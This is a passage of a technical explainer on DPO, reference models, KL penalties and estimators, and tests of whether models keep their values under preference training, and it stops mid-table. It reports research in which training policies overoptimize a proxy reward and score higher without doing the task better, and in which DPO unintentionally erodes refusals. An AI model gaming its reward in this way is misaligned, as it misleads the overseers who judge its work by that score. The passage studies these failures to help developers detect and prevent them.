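Most datasets, however, record only one choice per pair. Taken literally, this means $\alpha$ is 1 and the ideal margin is infinite. No finite amount of drift then minimizes the loss, and the policy stops moving only because gradients shrink, examples conflict or training ends. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with variants including identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets a finite target. IPO's loss is $(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1/2\tau)^2$, so with $\tau$ at 0.1 the loss is lowest when the policy's margin exceeds the reference margin by exactly 5 nats. In the paper's tests with Mistral models, IPO did worse than DPO on chat benchmarks.

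### The reference model's ranking usually survives

DPO rewards improvement over the reference margin, so a policy can reach a very low loss while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one in most pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

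Chen and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% correctly, while the formula for the ideal policy predicted about 99%. To see how this happens, they trained GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with DPO on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening margins that were already positive.

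A policy ranks a pair correctly when its margin is at least zero. Setting $\Delta_\theta$ to zero in the loss shows how low the loss on that pair has to go:

$$\mathcal{L} \leq -\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 10 nats below that of the rejected one. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall below 0.31 before the trained policy ranks the preferred answer higher. If the gap is 50 nats, the loss must fall below 0.007. Length alone can create gaps this large. A 300-token answer that averages −1 nat per token has a log-probability 100 nats below that of a 200-token answer with the same average, so low ranking accuracy partly reflects labelers' preference for long answers.

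In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Liu and Cohan measured what happens as beta falls. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one Mistral and one Tulu 2, on about 64,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

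| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral reward accuracy (%) | Mistral ranking accuracy (%) | Tulu score | Tulu reward accuracy (%) | Tulu ranking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
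| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 | 70.4 | Degenerate | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Reward accuracy hardly changes over a twentyfold range of beta. Ranking accuracy rises a lot, but only at betas where the models are close to producing degenerate text. The Tulu run with a beta of 0.005 did produce degenerate text, but it ranked 68% of pairs correctly, more than any other Tulu run. The models are old, but the results show that a beta that improves a model can be close to one that ruins it.

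Liu and colleagues traced some of this sensitivity to individual tokens. As beta fell, a small group of tokens became far less likely, with some log-probabilities dropping by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability. Because this token ends a response, the outputs also got longer. The loss uses the log-probabilities of whole responses, so it doesn't distinguish a small change spread over hundreds of tokens from a drastic change to one.

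High ranking accuracy is a doubtful goal, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy's weights were near those of the reference model. As the weights moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

The baseline need not be the policy's starting point, and some variants of DPO update it during training. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the Mistral policy's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. The same reference left the Tulu policy at 7.85, below its score before training, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reference raised it slightly, to 11.17. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy and reference need a similar ancestry. With compatible references, the best beta was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as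 its own reference. A developer who changes the reference therefore has to tune beta again, and DPO then keeps the policy close to the new reference's behavior instead of the policy's original behavior.

### Premature satisfaction

The gradient of the loss explains why so few rankings flip. For one pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\left(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\right) \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

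The sigmoid factor is a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference margin. With a beta of 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the weight in the business-plan example is $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12. The pair then has little influence on training, although the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the flattering answer as the candid one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction.

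At a beta of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 only when the policy's margin is 20 nats above the reference model's. That can still be too early for long responses, because a policy that starts at a margin of −30 will have reached only −10.

Whether "premature" is a fair description depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model. If three quarters of raters prefer the candid answer, the ideal margin at a beta of 1 is −1.9, as calculated above, and a policy at −1 has already overshot it. The KL-penalized objective combines the raters' preferences with the reference model's odds, which here are heavily against the candid answer. A developer who wants the policy to rank responses exactly as the raters do needs a different objective.

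A better reference model only partly solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues computed the reference margins of UltraFeedback's training pairs under three versions of Llama-3-8B. The better-trained versions gave fewer negative margins, but even a version already trained on preferences gave negative margins for about 45% of pairs.

Their fix changes one line of code, replacing the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative:

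$$\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$$

With everything else the same, this raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the new model won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks, but that version used a stronger reference model and required an extra margin of 10 on every pair. In their ablation on Llama 3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, of which clipping alone accounted for 4.7.

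Clipping also removes some of the reference model's protection against bad data. Suppose a labeling error marks a harmful answer as better than a refusal, and the reference margin is −30. Under ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1, the weight on this pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when the policy's margin reaches −10. With clipping, the weight starts at 0.95 and is still 0.73 at −10. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify errors where the reference model is right and the label is wrong. The reference model matters most on those pairs for someone trying to preserve a model's refusals.

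### The constraint holds only on the data

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for two responses, so it stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B each about half the time and C once in a trillion, and the dataset only compares A with B. A policy that writes C 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B has the same DPO loss as the reference model, even though its reverse KL from that model is about 27 nats.

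*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result. It assumes that the implicit rewards of A and B nearly match the true rewards, which the loss by itself doesn't ensure, and that the reference model gives C zero probability. If both implicit rewards are slightly too low, the probabilities of A and B add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to C, which makes the reverse KL infinite. At a beta of 0.1, a shortfall of only 0.01 in each reward leaves almost 10% of the probability for C. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL would be finite, but nothing in the loss keeps it small.

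Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does limit the divergence, at least if it finds the optimal policy. When the reward model's scores all lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy can earn more than $2R'$ above the reference model's average. The optimal policy can't pay more in penalty than it gains in reward, since otherwise the reference model would score better. Hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \leq \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

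For scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This is loose, but it applies to everything the policy writes, whereas DPO's constraint applies to the responses in its training dataset.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose adding a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss, estimated from fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. They call the method HyPO, a name Yuan and colleagues also use for their unrelated clipping method. On Reddit summaries, the penalty reduced the divergence of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so ordinary DPO had moved the larger model by at least 1.3 nats per token, even though DPO is supposed to constrain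 the KL divergence.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The margin still grows if the rejected response loses more. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that the probability of the preferred answer can fall during training, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell by more than half, and "No" and "Never" became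 likelier.

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. It scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, in a toy model with one dimension for agreement, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The difference is then +0.5, which points toward "Yes". The push lowers the score of "Never" most, so the margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but it also lowers the score of "No" and raises the score of "Yes".

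Longer responses have a hidden state at every token. For these, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

When models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability in the subsets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict this drop.

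The same effect can destroy a behaviour that training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model identified the refusals. The researchers always ranked a refusal above a compliant answer and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals.

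After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Training included no reward for helpfulness that would have favored compliance. The reference model, which in Llama's case refused about three quarters of the requests, was part of the loss throughout, but it was used only to score the two answers in each preference pair, not the compliant answers that the policy had begun to write.

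Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the damage but raised refusal rates less. A developer using DPO to reinforce a value should check for pairs in which both responses already express it, since these can do more harm than good.

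Displacement can also be useful. Song and colleagues describe a model with three equally likely responses, where the second lies halfway between the first and the third in the model's features. If people prefer the second to the first, training shifts the weights toward the features that distinguish the second from the first, and the third response gains most. A shift of one unit in each weight changes the probabilities from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. This helps if the third response is the best one, even though it never appeared in the data, but the DPO loss would be just as low if that response were the worst.

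### Training without a reference model

If the reference model holds back corrections on the training pairs and does little elsewhere, developers might reasonably drop it. SimPO, the best-known reference-free method, uses the average log-probability per token as its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the policy's average log-probabilities per token for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin. Beta only scales the reward in this formula and is unrelated to a KL penalty, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 aren't comparable with DPO's.

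Meng and colleagues argue that a training objective should match how people use the model, which generates text without a reference model. After DPO, the model assigned a higher average log-probability to the preferred response in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO, their reference-free method, also did better on chat benchmarks, with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 21.5 against DPO's 15.1 for a Mistral model and 44.7 against 40.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Yuan and colleagues retrained models with both methods in 2026, SimPO still led on that measure by 3 to 6 points for all four models in their main comparison.

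Removing the reference model does not alone explain SimPO's advantage. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference margin from DPO's loss without replacing it, the best version scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. Their well-tuned DPO model also beat ORPO, another reference-free method, which had earlier outperformed a DPO model trained with a beta of 0.1. Some reported gains over DPO may therefore be due to a poor choice of beta for the DPO model.

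Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that the core of SimPO follows from maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, which encourages a policy to spread its probability widely. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty toward a reference that assigns every response the same probability. This uniform reference takes the place of the reference model, but it has no fluency, knowledge or refusals to preserve. Meng and colleagues nevertheless measured a low KL divergence from the starting model after SimPO training, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models.

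These safeguards were not enough when the policy trained on its own fresh outputs. Çağatan and Akgün compared the entropy bonus with an ordinary KL penalty in reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where the KL-penalized runs were stable, all three models with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a learning rate 20 times lower, and never beat the model it started from. At lower learning rates the smallest model trained well, but it did equally well without the bonus.

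As the policy drifts, the KL penalty pulls it back toward the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus gives higher rewards to responses the policy is unlikely to produce, including nonsense. Tighter clipping of each update didn't help the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable, but the difference between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was large and appeared at every size.

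Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the reference model mainly supplies a modest margin in training on fixed pairs, and that SimPO's constant $\gamma$ can replace it. They cite a DPO run in which the average reference margin in each batch stayed within a narrow range. But batch averages don't show most of the variation between pairs, and Yuan and colleagues found many positive and many negative margins. A constant margin can't restrain the policy more on pairs where the reference model strongly disagrees with the label.

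On current evidence, a developer who cares only about chat quality and trains briefly on fixed pairs can probably do without a reference model. These comparisons are less useful to a developer who wants to keep particular behaviours, because win rates don't show which behaviours survived. Dropping the reference model also doesn't remove the risk of likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to SimPO. A KL penalty on the policy's own samples, like the one Song and colleagues added, addresses that risk more directly than the reference margin does, because it covers responses the policy has started to write.

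## Measuring how far the policy has drifted

DPO never computes a KL divergence, and reinforcement-learning code only estimates one from the responses in the current batch. To measure how far the policy has moved, a developer has to choose the prompts, which model generates the responses, and whether to count drift per token or per response. When responses are long, the per-response figure can be a thousand times the per-token figure.

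### Which prompts, whose samples, how often

A KL penalty covers only the training prompts, so the policy can stay close to the reference on those prompts while changing on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence, measured on an earlier task's prompts and partial responses, limits how much average reward the policy can lose on that task. A small KL on the current task ensures the same limit only when the two tasks' data are similar. Someone who trains a model to write code and wants to keep its refusals should therefore also measure KL on requests the model ought to refuse.

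Measuring reverse KL requires new responses from the policy at every check, while forward KL can reuse a single set generated by the reference model. The developer stores those responses with their log-probabilities under the reference model, so later checks only require computing their log-probabilities under the policy. Forward KL is also more sensitive to behaviour the policy has dropped, so it suits prompts about behaviour worth keeping. Reverse KL is better at revealing new behaviour, and a trainer that applies a KL penalty already has the log-probabilities needed to estimate it.

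In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Checking the retention prompts every 20 or 30 steps should give at least one reading in that window. Besides KL, Verma logs the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens), the mean and standard deviation of the reward, the gradient's size and the rate of badly formatted outputs. A developer also needs a held-out score that training doesn't optimize. Response length and the largest log-ratio on any single token are worth adding, because an average KL can hide changes in both.

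### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers average an estimate over sampled ones. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ that the policy wrote. The three common estimates are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4$, or 0.193 nats.

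| | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | | | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

k1 and k3 have the right average, while k2 is about 11% too low. k3 equals k1 plus $\rho - 1$, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and here offsets much of the variation in k1. To bring the standard error down to 0.01 nats, a developer would need about 3,100 samples with k1 but only 380 with k3.

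k3 loses its advantage when the policy has nearly stopped producing a response that the reference model often writes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that its variance can be infinite. If the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.999 and 0.001, the true KL is 0.685 nats, but k3 is 0.193 for A and about 493 for B. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case k3 gives an estimate of 0.193, less than a third of the true value, while k1 gives 0.692. Logging both takes little compute, and a persistent gap between them suggests that the policy has nearly dropped a response the reference model favors.

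Both estimates also require samples from the current policy. Suppose the batch came from an older version with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy has since moved to 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging over that batch gives −0.085 for k1 and 0.290 for k3, although the true KL is 0.193. Multiplying each sample's estimate by the sample's current probability divided by its old one removes the error. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mismatch of this kind in GRPO's KL term.

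### Why an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient

Updating the policy's weights changes the estimate for each response, and it also changes how often the policy writes that response. The gradient of the average therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

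The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. The first comes from how the estimate changes on fixed samples, and the second from how the policy's distribution over samples changes. Code that puts the estimate in the loss computes only the first part, and code that subtracts it from the reward computes only the second. Even when the estimate has the right average, either part alone can give a gradient in the wrong direction.

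*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with betas from 0.05 to 1. The table compares the training results with the gradients from the two-response example, taken with respect to the log-odds of response A. The correct gradient is positive because moving the policy back to the reference model requires making A less likely.

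| Estimate | Position | Gradient in the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.222 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable at most betas for Llama and at high betas for Qwen |
| k3 | Reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 | Loss | 0.300 | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |
| k3 | Both | 0.222 (correct) | More accurate than k3 in the loss |

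The gradient in the third row is negative because k3 is never below zero. The policy already writes response B less often than the reference model does, yet k3 penalizes B by 0.584 and A by only 0.095, so training makes B even rarer. With k1, B gets a bonus of 0.916, which moves the policy back toward the reference model.

k2 has the opposite combination of properties. Its average is wrong, but Liu and colleagues prove that putting it in the loss gives the correct gradient when the samples are fresh. They also show why k3 in the loss, the usual GRPO choice, restrains new behaviour weakly. For a response that the policy finds 1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct gradient has a coefficient of 6.9, while k3's coefficient can never exceed 1.

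At a beta of 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen scores that were on average 6.2% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics than k3 in the loss, and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which training didn't cover. Llama's relative gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences. Part of the gap may reflect the strength of the penalty, because the same beta restrains the policy by different amounts under the two methods, and raising beta reduced accuracy with both. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show which method better preserves a model's values.

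Verma recommends putting the KL term in the reward and recording, for every run, which estimator was used and where it was applied. Two runs with the same beta and similar KL curves may have had quite different penalties, and this record would show the difference.

### Per-token and per-response KL

The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so KL adds up along the response:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

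A drift as small as 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, the total that Ziegler and colleagues targeted in their sentiment runs.

Drift per token can fall while total drift rises. If a policy goes from 200-token answers at 0.02 nats per token to 800-token answers at 0.01, drift per token halves but total drift doubles from 4 to 8 nats. This is a realistic problem because reinforcement learning often makes responses longer.

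The average KL per token also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one response has 10 tokens at 0.5 nats each and another has 990 tokens at 0.005 nats each, so each has drifted by about 5 nats. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.01 nats per token, while averaging within each response first gives 0.25. Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5 as a starting point for an alarm. On a 1,000-token response, 0.5 nats per token would be 500 nats in total, so anyone who borrows such a threshold has to check what their training library averages over.

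Even a correct total doesn't show where in the response the change is, so a developer should also look at the tokens with the largest log-ratios and the text around them.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, present the best evidence that KL measures something that matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and measured how far its scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than supervised fine-tuned models that did equally well on the new task. Across both methods, a curve predicting forgetting from forward KL on the new task's prompts accounted for 71% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.71$).

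Shenfeld and colleagues compared predictors of forgetting using an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. The classifier first learned to recognize clothing and to label digits as odd or even. It then trained on the digits alone, while the researchers tracked how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL on the digits predicted this forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, and reverse KL with 0.93. Measures based on weights scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in internal activations between 0.52 and 0.55. In this experiment, at least, the reverse KL that trainers already log predicted forgetting nearly as well as forward KL.

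They also tested whether KL was more than a correlate of forgetting. Many labelings of the digits were equally correct, because any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labeling closest in KL to the original model. This classifier forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that a model's final distribution matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

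The relationship between KL and forgetting is less reliable in other settings. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) looked for it in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that were learning new facts. On one dataset, higher KL went with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following, but on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, it often went with less forgetting of instruction-following. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. These results don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, but the curve from one project may not apply to another.

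None of this work shows that KL predicts the loss of values. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* mostly test knowledge and skills. A policy could lose a value with very little increase in KL, so finding out whether it has requires behavioural tests.

### Low KL and preserved ability can come apart

KL measures how much the policy has changed, whether for better or worse. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, provide an example in supervised fine-tuning. Their method selects training examples that should improve a target skill while limiting drift on a set of protected prompts. It predicts this drift from the planned change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$:

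$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small weight change in each direction affects the model's probabilities on the protected prompts. Two weight changes of the same size can therefore have very different predicted drift.

Jung and colleagues compared SAFE-DRIFT with three other ways of selecting data. DSIR matches word patterns in the target examples, LESS matches their gradients, and Prismatic selects for variety. The table shows average results for 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The protected prompts tested social bias and truthfulness in the medical experiment and school mathematics in the emotional-support experiment.

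| Target skill | Selection method | KL on protected prompts (nats per token) | Change in protected score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | DSIR | 4.21 | −8.1 |
| Medical questions | SAFE-DRIFT | 4.00 | −3.5 |
| Medical questions | LESS with a KL penalty | 1.97 | +0.7 |
| Medical questions | Prismatic with a KL penalty | 1.53 | +0.9 |
| Emotional support | DSIR | 0.317 | +6.5 |
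| Emotional support | Prismatic | 0.364 | +6.9 |
| Emotional support | LESS | 0.368 | +7.2 |
| Emotional support | SAFE-DRIFT | 0.391 | +8.4 |

In the medical experiment, models with lower KL scored better on the protected benchmarks. In the emotional-support experiment, the order reversed, and the model that had drifted furthest on mathematics problems was the best at them. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest KL would have picked the weakest. Prismatic and LESS are too close to rank in that experiment, given the variation between runs, but DSIR and SAFE-DRIFT differ clearly on both measures, and all four models improved as they drifted.

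Jung and colleagues also give a bound that shows how little KL guarantees about a particular behaviour. Averaged over prompts, the probability of any chosen kind of bad response can rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the whole response. At 0.02 nats, the increase is at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer rules out any increase. Most of the per-response divergences measured in reinforcement learning and DPO are well above 2 nats.

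The bound applies only to the kinds of prompts used in the measurement. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the measured drift can be smaller than the true drift if the set of protected prompts leaves out some behaviour.

### Rising reward, rising KL and a falling held-out score

KL is most useful when a developer reads it alongside a score that training doesn't optimize. Verma's catalog of failures includes reference drift, in which the training reward keeps rising, KL from the reference model climbs without levelling off, and a held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Judged by the reward alone, training appears to be succeeding, but the policy is scoring higher without doing the task better. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern under controlled conditions, where the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell.

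Rising KL alone doesn't distinguish this failure from learning, since a policy has to change to improve. Verma therefore recommends stopping or rolling back when KL spikes and the held-out score falls at the same time. The suggested remedies for reference drift are a beta of at least 0.001, an earlier stop, and a fixed reference model if the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities. These rules come from one practitioner's experience and haven't been tested in controlled experiments.

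Before blaming drift, a developer should rule out a formatting error. If training and evaluation wrap the prompt in different chat templates, the reward can also rise while the held-out score falls. Verma distinguishes the two by the rate of badly formatted outputs, which is high during evaluation and zero during training when the templates differ.

### Distances between representations and between weights

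A model's internal representations can change even when its benchmark scores don't. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original Qwen model and its fine-tuned versions, and checked whether paragraphs with similar representations in the original also had similar representations in each fine-tuned version. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well. This test can reveal broad changes on text unrelated to training, but it doesn't show which behaviours changed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for more specific changes by measuring forward KL on tasks the model should retain and checking whether the internal circuits that perform them remain intact.

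Distance between weights is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs no prompts, but it is hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models could change a lot without forgetting, and that forgetting sometimes came with only small weight changes. The number format can also distort the measurement. In their runs, reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched, but only because the 16-bit format rounded small updates away. When they used 32-bit numbers, the weights no longer appeared untouched, and performance stayed the same.

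SAFE-DRIFT weights the distance by its effect on protected prompts, which makes it more informative but doesn't replace measuring KL. When Jung and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on code, the predicted drift with SAFE-DRIFT was about a twelfth of that with randomly chosen data, but the measured KL was slightly higher, at 0.0127 nats per token versus 0.0106.

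## Testing whether values survived, or only wording and style

There are two views on whether a KL penalty preserves a model's values on prompts it doesn't cover. One is that it does, because the same weights produce every answer. If a model has to keep answering medical questions much as it did before, it may have little room to become dishonest about money. The other is that the penalty protects behaviour only on the prompts where training enforces it, because a network with billions of weights can satisfy the penalty there and change freely on everything else.

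A developer could test the two views by penalizing drift on cookery prompts while teaching the model a new task, then measuring its honesty about cookery, nutrition and tax. The first view predicts that its honesty will hold up about equally well in all three subjects, while the second predicts that it will hold up on cookery and get worse as the questions move further from cookery. The developer also needs to compare this model with one trained without the penalty that has learned the new task equally well, because a model that has learned less will usually have drifted less too. Removing the penalty and continuing to train also helps. If the model's values then change within a few updates, the penalty was only holding back a change that training still favoured.

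### Political stances under preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO.

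To measure stances, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers took the average of these probabilities as the model's value on that topic. Two of them checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

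Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's stances quickly. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, so part of the apparent neutrality is refusal to answer. A developer who freezes a checkpoint after fine-tuning preserves these leanings, even if no one chose them.

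Preference training on UltraFeedback had smaller effects, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal, though that description fits some topics better than others. No stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 13 points under DPO, but support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. SimPO has no reference model, so a reference model can't explain why any stances stayed stable under SimPO. A more likely explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so training on them puts little pressure on stances.

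Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The table shows what happened to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model when training favored the opposing answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
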